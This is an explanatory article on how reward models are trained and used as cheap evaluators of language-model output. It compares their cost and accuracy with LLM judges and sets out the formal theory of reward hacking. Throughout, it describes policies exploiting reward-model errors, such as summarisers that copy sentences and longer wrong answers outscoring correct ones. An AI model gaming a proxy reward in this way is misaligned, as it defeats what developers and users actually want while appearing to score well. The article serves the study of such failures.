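# Reward models as cheap evaluators of language-model outputs, and what reward hacking does to their scores

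## What is a reward model, and how is it used to score and to train?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like that answer compared with other answers to the same prompt. Developers of large language models (programs that generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use reward models in two ways. In evaluation, they use the number as a score when human grading would be too slow or too expensive. In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers get higher scores. The best-known such training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

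Developers use reward models because no simple program can check whether a summary is faithful or a piece of advice is useful. Programs can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct, and developers now train on those automatic checks too. People can judge faithfulness and usefulness, more or less, but training needs far more judgements than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise. A run used two million sampled outputs, but they had human labels for only about 60,000 examples, so they used a reward model to supply the missing judgements.

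### From a human comparison to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) uses posts from Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is at the beach the next day. Two machine-written summaries of the post keep different details. Summary A says that it is his first date ever, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous and excited. Summary B mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. A paid labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. Suppose the labeller picks A. The post, the two summaries and the choice are then added to the dataset as one record.

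In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute scores instead of comparisons, but found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful.

To build a scorer from a set of choices, Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token. They added a small new layer, a *scalar head*, which outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the values in the network's last internal state. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the head uses the state at the answer's final token, when the network has processed both the prompt and the whole answer. The head starts with random weights, so its initial scores are meaningless.

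Training ties the scores to the human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If the network gives A the score $r_A$ and B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point above B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%, since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If A scores 1 point *below* B, the chance is 27%. Elo ratings in chess likewise use the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

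The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the choice the labeller actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the network already scores A higher by 1, the loss on this record is 0.31. If it scores B higher by 1, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss equals one minus the predicted probability of the human choice, so training changes the weights a lot when the network ranks a pair wrongly and very little when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. After training on tens of thousands of such records (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832), the network can score summaries that no labeller has seen.

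### What the number means

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged. The two answers in a comparison always belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. Human choices therefore do not determine the zero point, and researchers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

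So a score of 1.4 alone doesn't indicate how good an answer is. If an answer to a cooking question scores 2.0 and an answer to a legal question scores 0.5, the cooking answer isn't necessarily better. We can still compare two language models by their average scores if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels when we subtract one average from the other.

A gap also predicts how often people will choose one answer over another, which is a little different from measuring how much better that answer is. A may win 73 comparisons in 100 because nearly everyone finds it slightly better but the judgements are noisy, or because about a quarter of the readers firmly prefer the other answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same gap of 1. Disagreement, whether from noise or from differing preferences, is common even under careful supervision. The labellers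 Stiennon and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Another way to automate grading is to use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades answers in text. The judge receives instructions much like those for a human labeller, along with the question and one or two answers, and gives a verdict. In a widely copied version, which Lambert reprints, the judge is told to write a short explanation followed by a code for "first answer", "second answer" or "tie", and not to favour an answer for its length or position. A script then extracts the verdict from the text. Some developers train a model specifically to judge answers.

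The literature uses "reward model" in more than one sense. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes discriminative reward models, which map an answer straight to a score, from generative ones, which write a critique first. Many papers therefore call LLM judges "generative reward models", but the practical difference is large enough to justify separate names. A reward model in the narrow sense has no instructions that anyone could read or edit, because its standard of quality lies entirely in weights fitted to past comparisons. A developer can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, though the judge has to generate text for every verdict.

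### Grading, filtering, selecting, training

The simplest use of a reward model is to score a fixed set of existing answers, so the scores don't affect the answers. Someone then averages the scores or compares two systems prompt by prompt.

Developers also use the scores to filter training data. They have a language model write several answers to each prompt, then fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. One selection rule keeps the top answer to each prompt. The first prompt's answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so this rule keeps the first answer. Another rule keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, which in this example include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule compares scores across prompts, but Bradley–Terry training does not determine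 how those scores compare.

*Best-of-n* uses the same generate-and-score routine without fine-tuning the language model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. The reward model has no influence on the output when n = 1, but its influence is large by n = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning is the most thorough of the four uses. It treats the language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. For the beach post, a policy might give one exact summary a probability of one in a thousand and another one in a million. RLHF, as Stiennon and colleagues ran it, has three steps:

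1. Collect human comparisons between sampled answers.
2. Fit a reward model to the comparisons.
3. Let the policy write answers, score each complete answer with the reward model, and change the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The third step repeats many thousands of times, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers can then collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the process.

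Left to itself, the third step can push the policy into strange territory. Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues after them, therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π₀ the policy it started from, and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty is larger for an answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start. It is meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

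The average of the logarithm in that formula over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as it is here. If a policy once chose between two answers at 50/50 and now chooses at 90/10, it has moved 0.37 nats. Best-of-n also changes the distribution of answers, even though it changes no weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for this case, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 6 for n = 1,000.

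### True reward, proxy reward, gold judge

All four uses substitute a measurable score, the *proxy reward*, for the *true reward*, which is what people actually want from an answer. For Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues took the true reward to be how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. A careful reader can judge that for one summary at a time, but no program computes it. The proxy reward is the score a reward model returns, such as 1.4 for summary A.

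Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward is slow because a person must judge every sample. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model, called a *gold judge*, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Treating the gold judge's scores as true doesn't bring them closer to what people want, but they can be computed for any answer, so the gap between gold and proxy scores is easy to plot.

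The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after a British economist who wrote about monetary policy, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### How the method developed

Language-processing researchers encountered *reward hacking*, a gain in proxy reward that comes with a loss of true reward, before they had reward models in the modern sense. Their standard metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. In the mid-2010s, several groups began using these metrics as rewards for reinforcement learning, since people would grade the models by them anyway. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the resulting models scored very well but produced text that was not fluent. Later metrics that compared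 meaning instead of wording reduced the problem considerably.

The other line of work began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. One network learned a reward that predicted these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, while a second learned to act to increase that reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, partly because this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

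Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, building both the policy and the reward model from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their summarisers, which they called "smart copiers", mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have checked for copied text as a shortcut. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and supervised their labellers much more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate such references. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), then applied the same method to general instructions.

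By then, reward models had replaced ROUGE for both scoring outputs and training models. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same thing under different names, yet in a sample of papers from the two fields, fewer than 10% of citations were to work in the other field. Reward-model researchers mainly train models to raise the score, while researchers who work on metrics mainly use it to measure output quality.

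Often the same reward model has to both train a policy and score its answers. Suppose a developer trains a policy against a reward model, and on some prompt the new answer scores 2 points above the old one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the new answer about 88 times in 100. But the reward model learned to predict human choices on answers that had not yet been optimised against it, and the new answer comes from a policy trained to raise its score. The answer may really be that much better, or part of the 2 points may come from errors in the reward model that training has exploited. The score would be the same in either case. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how hard one could optimise against a reward model before it "starts giving useless evaluations".

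## How cheap and how accurate are reward models as evaluators?

Developers accept this uncertainty mainly because reward models cost so little to run. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives the example of a developer grading 10,000 answers during fine-tuning. At an illustrative $5 a judgement, human graders would cost $50,000 per round. An LLM judge at a cent a judgement would cost $100. A scorer that writes no text could do the job for less than $10 at autumn 2026 prices.

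### Where the saving comes from

A language model generates text one token at a time, and it has to run its whole network for each token. Processing a finished text takes much less computing time, because the network can handle all the tokens together in one *forward pass*. A reward model needs only one such pass per answer, so scoring an answer takes considerably less computing time than generating it, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

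An LLM judge reads the same text as a reward model, but then it also writes. In one comparison in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the judge produced about 900 tokens per verdict and the reward model produced one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. If a judge reads 600 tokens and writes a 300-token explanation for each verdict, a thousand verdicts cost $1.50 for reading and $4.50 for writing. A scorer that writes nothing saves the $4.50, and it saves most of the $1.50 too, since scorers are usually cheaper per token. At one commercial scorer's price of $0.042 per million tokens, the reading costs about 2.5 cents.

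### Measured costs

The most recent price comparisons involve *decision models*. A decision model takes a question and a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. These aren't strictly reward models, since the user phrases the question and the company behind Jev, the original decision model, has not disclosed its training data. But they save money in the same way as reward models, so their prices are a reasonable guide.

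In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to score the individual steps of agent tasks. On four benchmarks for locating errors, they compared its cost with that of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, prompted as a judge. Jev scored every step, while Claude only had to name the earliest wrong one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared evaluators on whole answers in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They collected 5,003 human-labeled cases, each applying one criterion to one text (an essay, a chatbot's reply, a chemistry answer), and ran Jev and three lower-priced LLM judges on them. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) timed trained reward models against judges that write out their reasoning, and found the reward models faster and about as accurate or better.

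| Comparison | One item | Scorer that writes no text | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | an agent task with all its steps | $0.06 to 0.73 per 1,000 items; about 0.3 s each | $10.70 to 27.20 per 1,000 items; 7 to 10 s each |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | one criterion applied to one text | about $0.013 per 1,000 items; 29 s for all 5,003 | about $0.37 to 4.10 per 1,000 items; 859 to 6,298 s for all 5,003 |
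| Wang and colleagues | a benchmark task | under 0.1 s | over 10 s |
| Survey by Liu and colleagues | one sample | 18.7 s per 1,000 | 92.5 s per 1,000 |

The cost ratios range from about 5 to more than 300, so no single figure summarizes them well. They depend heavily on which judge is used and how much text it generates. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the LLM judges grade a whole list of criteria in one request instead of one criterion at a time, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from costing 325 times as much as Jev to 182 times as much. For someone training a model, the absolute cost probably matters more. Fan and colleagues paid under $20 for all the scoring in a 150-round training run, and the scoring took less than 2% of the running time.

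Jev, the cheap scorer, was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons against the human labels, significantly more accurate in another 4, and not significantly different in the remaining 19. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which a cheap scorer handles most cases and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such a cascade with their recorded verdicts. It cut the cost by more than half on most datasets, but with the lower-priced judges it never gained more than 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single evaluator. The LLM judges had repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, so they had little to correct.

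### What pairwise accuracy counts

The standard test of an evaluator is *pairwise accuracy*. Researchers take a set of prompts, each with two answers, where people have chosen the better answer or some reliable check has identified it. They then count how often the evaluator gives the better answer the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

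Guessing which of two answers is better gives 50% accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model gave to three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct explanation.

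In the pair the reward model ranked correctly, the correct answer scored only 0.01 higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a 50.2% chance that people prefer it. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so this near-tie counts as much as a gap of 3.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. *RM-Bench* includes pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. On these pairs, leading reward models of 2024 reached 46.6% accuracy, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

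Human disagreement limits how accurate an evaluator can be. On a collection of learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a human rater's mark matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51.4% of the time, which is better than it sounds because the scale had several levels. Accuracy also has to be compared with what simple rules achieve. On one set of assistant replies, a rule that gave every reply the same rating was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three LLM judges. On another set, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as any evaluator. A raw accuracy of 65% could therefore be impressive or worthless, depending on the dataset.

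### Single answers, whole systems and calibration

Gehrmann distinguishes *segment-level* performance, which is how well an evaluator ranks individual outputs, from *system-level* performance, which is how well it ranks whole systems. An evaluator can be good at either without being good at the other.

Suppose system A gives a better answer than system B on 70% of prompts, and an evaluator with random errors judges 60% of individual pairs correctly. The evaluator will prefer A's answer on about 54% of prompts. Over a thousand prompts, it will rank A first about 99% of the time, so an evaluator that is mediocre on individual pairs can still rank systems reliably. But if the evaluator slightly overrates bulleted lists and B uses them in every answer, the error favours B on every prompt, and averaging over more prompts won't remove it. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to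 the same prompt, so they depend on how accurately the evaluator judges individual answers (segment-level performance).

An evaluator is *calibrated* if the gap between two answers' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scored one. When the gap implies a 73% preference, people should choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time. Researchers usually sort an evaluator's predictions into bands and average the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies, which gives the *expected calibration error*. Rao and Callison-Burch could measure this error only for yes-or-no criteria. Jev's error was 6 to 10 percentage points. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had an error of 8 points on chemistry answers but 15 on health advice, where its probabilities were too extreme.

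Gehrmann criticizes reward-model benchmarks for reporting accuracy but not calibration. This omission matters because high accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration, and a 2-point lead means people will prefer an answer 88% of the time only if the scores are calibrated.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual test harder. In most of the benchmark, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the evaluator must give the right one the highest score, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Older benchmarks often took prompts from the tests that researchers later used to measure the trained policy, which can make a benchmark look more predictive than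 it is.

The labels came mostly from checks of correctness. Programs checked whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, so an evaluator can do well on those questions partly by agreeing with other language models.

The Ties domain partly addresses Gehrmann's complaint. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 2.1, "green" 1.9 and "brown" −0.5, the reward model meets both criteria. If the scores are 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the order is still correct, but the gap between the two correct answers is much larger than the gap between "green" and "brown", so a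 policy trained on these scores would mostly learn to answer "red".

Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score in Malik and colleagues' results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more expensive model used as an LLM judge, ranked a few places lower.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
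| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Maths is the exception, probably because a judge can work through a problem before giving its verdict, while a reward model has to spot the error in one pass. The same pattern appears on longer answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), where most reward models reached only about 70% on mathematical reasoning and judges that generate text exceeded 90%.

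Lail and Markham ran newer judges on the five domains other than Ties. With one call per answer and reasoning mode switched off, GPT-5.4 reached 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.3%. The best set-up, which averaged eight scores from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and added a one-sentence criterion for each domain, reached 85.8%. Skywork's scores on those five domains, weighted by the number of prompts in the same way, average about 89%.

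That comparison somewhat favors the reward model. The judges gave whole-number marks from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham counted a tie for first place as a mistake. Single marks from GPT-5.4 tied on 20% of prompts, whereas a reward model's decimal scores almost never tie. Judges that reason at length might also do better, though they would cost more, and stronger models have come out since. Leaderboards in general also call for caution. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

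### Accuracy varies by task

An average over six domains can hide large differences between tasks. Gehrmann noticed that nobody had tried an ordinary translation metric on a set of hard translation pairs, in which human raters had scored the two translations similarly. He ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better one 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. From English into German, it scored 68% to GPT-4o's 61%. On translations into English it lost, with 59% to 71% from German and 59% to 77% from Chinese. A score of 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so CometKiwi's accuracy on translations into Chinese is a poor guide to its accuracy on translations into English.

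Gehrmann's other experiment used 7,793 summaries with human verdicts on whether the source article supports the summary. An older model trained on data from the same collection had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, while none of the prompted language models exceeded 0.50. Two of the prompted models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Agreement between evaluators is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

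### Do benchmark scores carry over to use?

A reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicts how well it does at best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tülu 3 8B, an open language model, on seven standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. They had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of their picks. This isn't very surprising, since the benchmark involves choosing the best of four answers, which is nearly the same task as choosing the best of 16.

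Benchmark scores were only a rough guide to how well reward models worked in reinforcement learning. The same team trained Tülu 3 8B with PPO against 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weak policies, so the benchmark helps to weed out bad ones. But well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a model trained on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model.

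Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark did noticeably worse when used in training. Malik and colleagues had either built these reward models on a different base model from the policy's or trained them on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The base model mismatch did the most harm, and often the policy did not improve at all. Lowering the KL penalty did not fix the problem, which did not show up on other benchmarks either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

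Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model's scores are spread. Razin and colleagues (2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, found that the variance of these scores across a policy's answers affects how well the policy learns. If every answer scores between 1.00 and 1.01, the reward model may rank them perfectly and still provide a very weak training signal.

### Designing a benchmark that predicts overoptimisation

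Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of benchmark predict *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy past the point where true reward peaks. They worked with 14 reward models for mathematics, where a correct final answer can stand in for true reward. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the best of n for increasing values of n. Kim and colleagues then fitted one curve, f, to the true reward of the picks and another, g, to their proxy reward. Their *degree of overoptimisation* is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

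$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and k marks the strongest optimisation tested. A value near 0 means that the proxy tracks the true reward closely throughout optimisation.

Measuring γ directly takes more than 500,000 scorings per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicted γ would save a lot of work. Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs. The table shows r² for six of them, with one of the two policies they used. Here r² is the share of the variation in γ between reward models that the benchmark score accounts for.

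| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| one human-written solution | one from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| one human-written solution | one from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| one human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| one human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | one GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| one human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
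| three from randomly chosen models | three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row uses the design of the original RewardBench's maths section, and it predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, because people skip steps, while the machine-written versions averaged 407. A reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones by length and style, without checking the maths. Having GPT-4o write out the human solutions step by step removed most of that clue, and r² rose from 0.25 to 0.82. Taking wrong answers from several models also helped a lot, but restyling a single wrong answer did not.

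The benchmark designs that predicted γ best were not the best at predicting how well a policy did after PPO. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise against tuning a benchmark to γ alone. The advice seems sound, but with only 14 reward models, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Maths is also an unusually clean case. A smaller check with nine reward models supported the approach for code, and more weakly for safety.

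### What static accuracy establishes

All these benchmarks test accuracy on a static set of answers, fixed before the evaluator scores them. A good result shows that the evaluator performs well on similar answers to similar prompts, from similar models that were not optimized for its score.

Optimisation changes which answers the reward model scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand has an odd feature that the reward model greatly overrates. RewardBench 2 has roughly 7,500 answers, so it would contain seven or eight of these, which could lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Best-of-1,000 sampling would produce at least one such answer on 63% of prompts, and the reward model would select one each time.

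## When can a reward function be hacked?

In that example, best-of-1,000 sampling goes wrong because the reward model badly overrates one kind of answer. A reward model without such gross errors may still be unsafe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the requirements for safety are strict. A reward model can rank a worse policy above a better one even if it ranks every answer to a prompt correctly.

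### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues cover reinforcement learning in general, where an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. A language model answering a prompt is a simple case, with one state (the prompt), one action (the whole answer) and one reward. The *value* of a policy π under a reward function R, written J(π), is the reward the policy earns on average. For a single prompt,

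$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y. If a policy gives an answer worth 1 on 70% of occasions and an answer worth 0 on the rest, its value is 0.7.

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from some policy π in the set to another, π′, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*. Because only a strict reversal counts, an unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same value when one is truly better, or different values when they are truly equal.

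A pair of reward functions is unhackable if either one is *trivial* on the set of policies, meaning it gives them all the same value. A trivial proxy can't reverse any ranking, but there is no point in optimising it. A pair is also unhackable if the two functions are *equivalent*, meaning they put the policies in exactly the same order, ties included. An equivalent proxy would be ideal, but building one means capturing everything about the true reward that affects the ranking.

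Developers would settle for a proxy that leaves out detail but never ranks a worse option above a better one. Skalse and colleagues define one version of this as a *simplification*. A simplification keeps all the ties in the true reward, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy here is a set of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the values add up. The proxy gives the robot 1 point for each room it cleans.

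| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When the kitchen is worth 2, cleaning more rooms is always better, because the best single room is worth 2 and the worst two together are worth 2.5. The proxy leaves out the differences between rooms but never reverses a preference, so it is a simplification of the true reward.

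When the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5. The proxy still scores the attic and bedroom higher, by 2 to 1, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. The proxy is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on how uneven the owner's values are, which the proxy doesn't record.

Leaving out a room can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose each room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything the proxy leaves out matters no more in total than any single thing it includes. This condition is hard for a chatbot's reward model to meet, because one false statement can matter more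 than several of the qualities the model detects.

### One prompt, three answers

The robot follows a fixed list of rooms, but a language model samples its answers, so its possible policies include every mixture of answers. Mixtures allow many more cases in which the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order. Suppose the robot may also vary its routine, the kitchen is worth 2, and the proxy still counts rooms. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten earns an average of 1.1 proxy points a day and has a true value of 1.15. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 proxy point a day but has a true value of 2. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is now hackable, although it was safe for fixed lists.

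The same thing can happen with a single prompt that has three possible answers:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (useless) | 0 | 0 |
| B (decent) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C (excellent) | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but it slightly underrates B. A policy that always gives B has a proxy value of 0.50 and a true value of 0.60. A policy that gives C 55% of the time and A 45% of the time has a value of 0.55 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05.

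A policy's value is its average reward, which depends on the spacing between rewards as well as their order. Suppose the true reward and the proxy both rank output C above B and B above A. Under the true reward, B is worth as much as a 60% chance of C with A otherwise. Under the proxy, B is worth only as much as a 50% chance. If a policy produces C between 50% and 60% of the time and A otherwise, the proxy therefore scores it above a policy that always produces B, while the true reward scores it below.

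Training on human comparisons gives little protection against this kind of error, because a Bradley–Terry gap reflects how often people choose one answer over another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same size. They also collected about 25,000 judgements of how much labellers would pay for improvements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. This test fairly strongly favours their method, because it scores both models on the kind of data that only one was trained on, but the result suggests that choices leave out much of the information about the size of an improvement.

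### Why mixtures leave no middle ground

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises the example. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. An *open set* of policies is one in which any small enough change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the set. The policies that give every answer a nonzero probability form such a set. So over the full range of policies, any useful proxy that drops detail from the true reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

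Under the theorem, two reward functions are unhackable over all policies only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent. The paper's abstract leaves out equivalent pairs, such as the true reward and twice that reward, which never conflict even when neither is constant.

The proof relies on J being linear in the probabilities, which is easiest to picture with three answers. Each policy is then a point in a triangle with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners. Because J is a weighted sum of the probabilities, policies with the same true value lie on a straight line. The line of policies with the same true value as "always B" runs from corner B to the point on the opposite side where C has a probability of 60%. The corresponding line for the proxy meets that side at 50%. Policies in the wedge between the two lines score higher than "always B" on the proxy but lower on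 the true reward.

The lines of equal true value are all parallel, and so are the lines of equal proxy value, so the same wedge exists at every point inside the triangle, however good the policy there already is. The wedge can disappear only if the two sets of lines are parallel to each other. In that case, the two rewards either increase in the same direction across the lines, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable everywhere.

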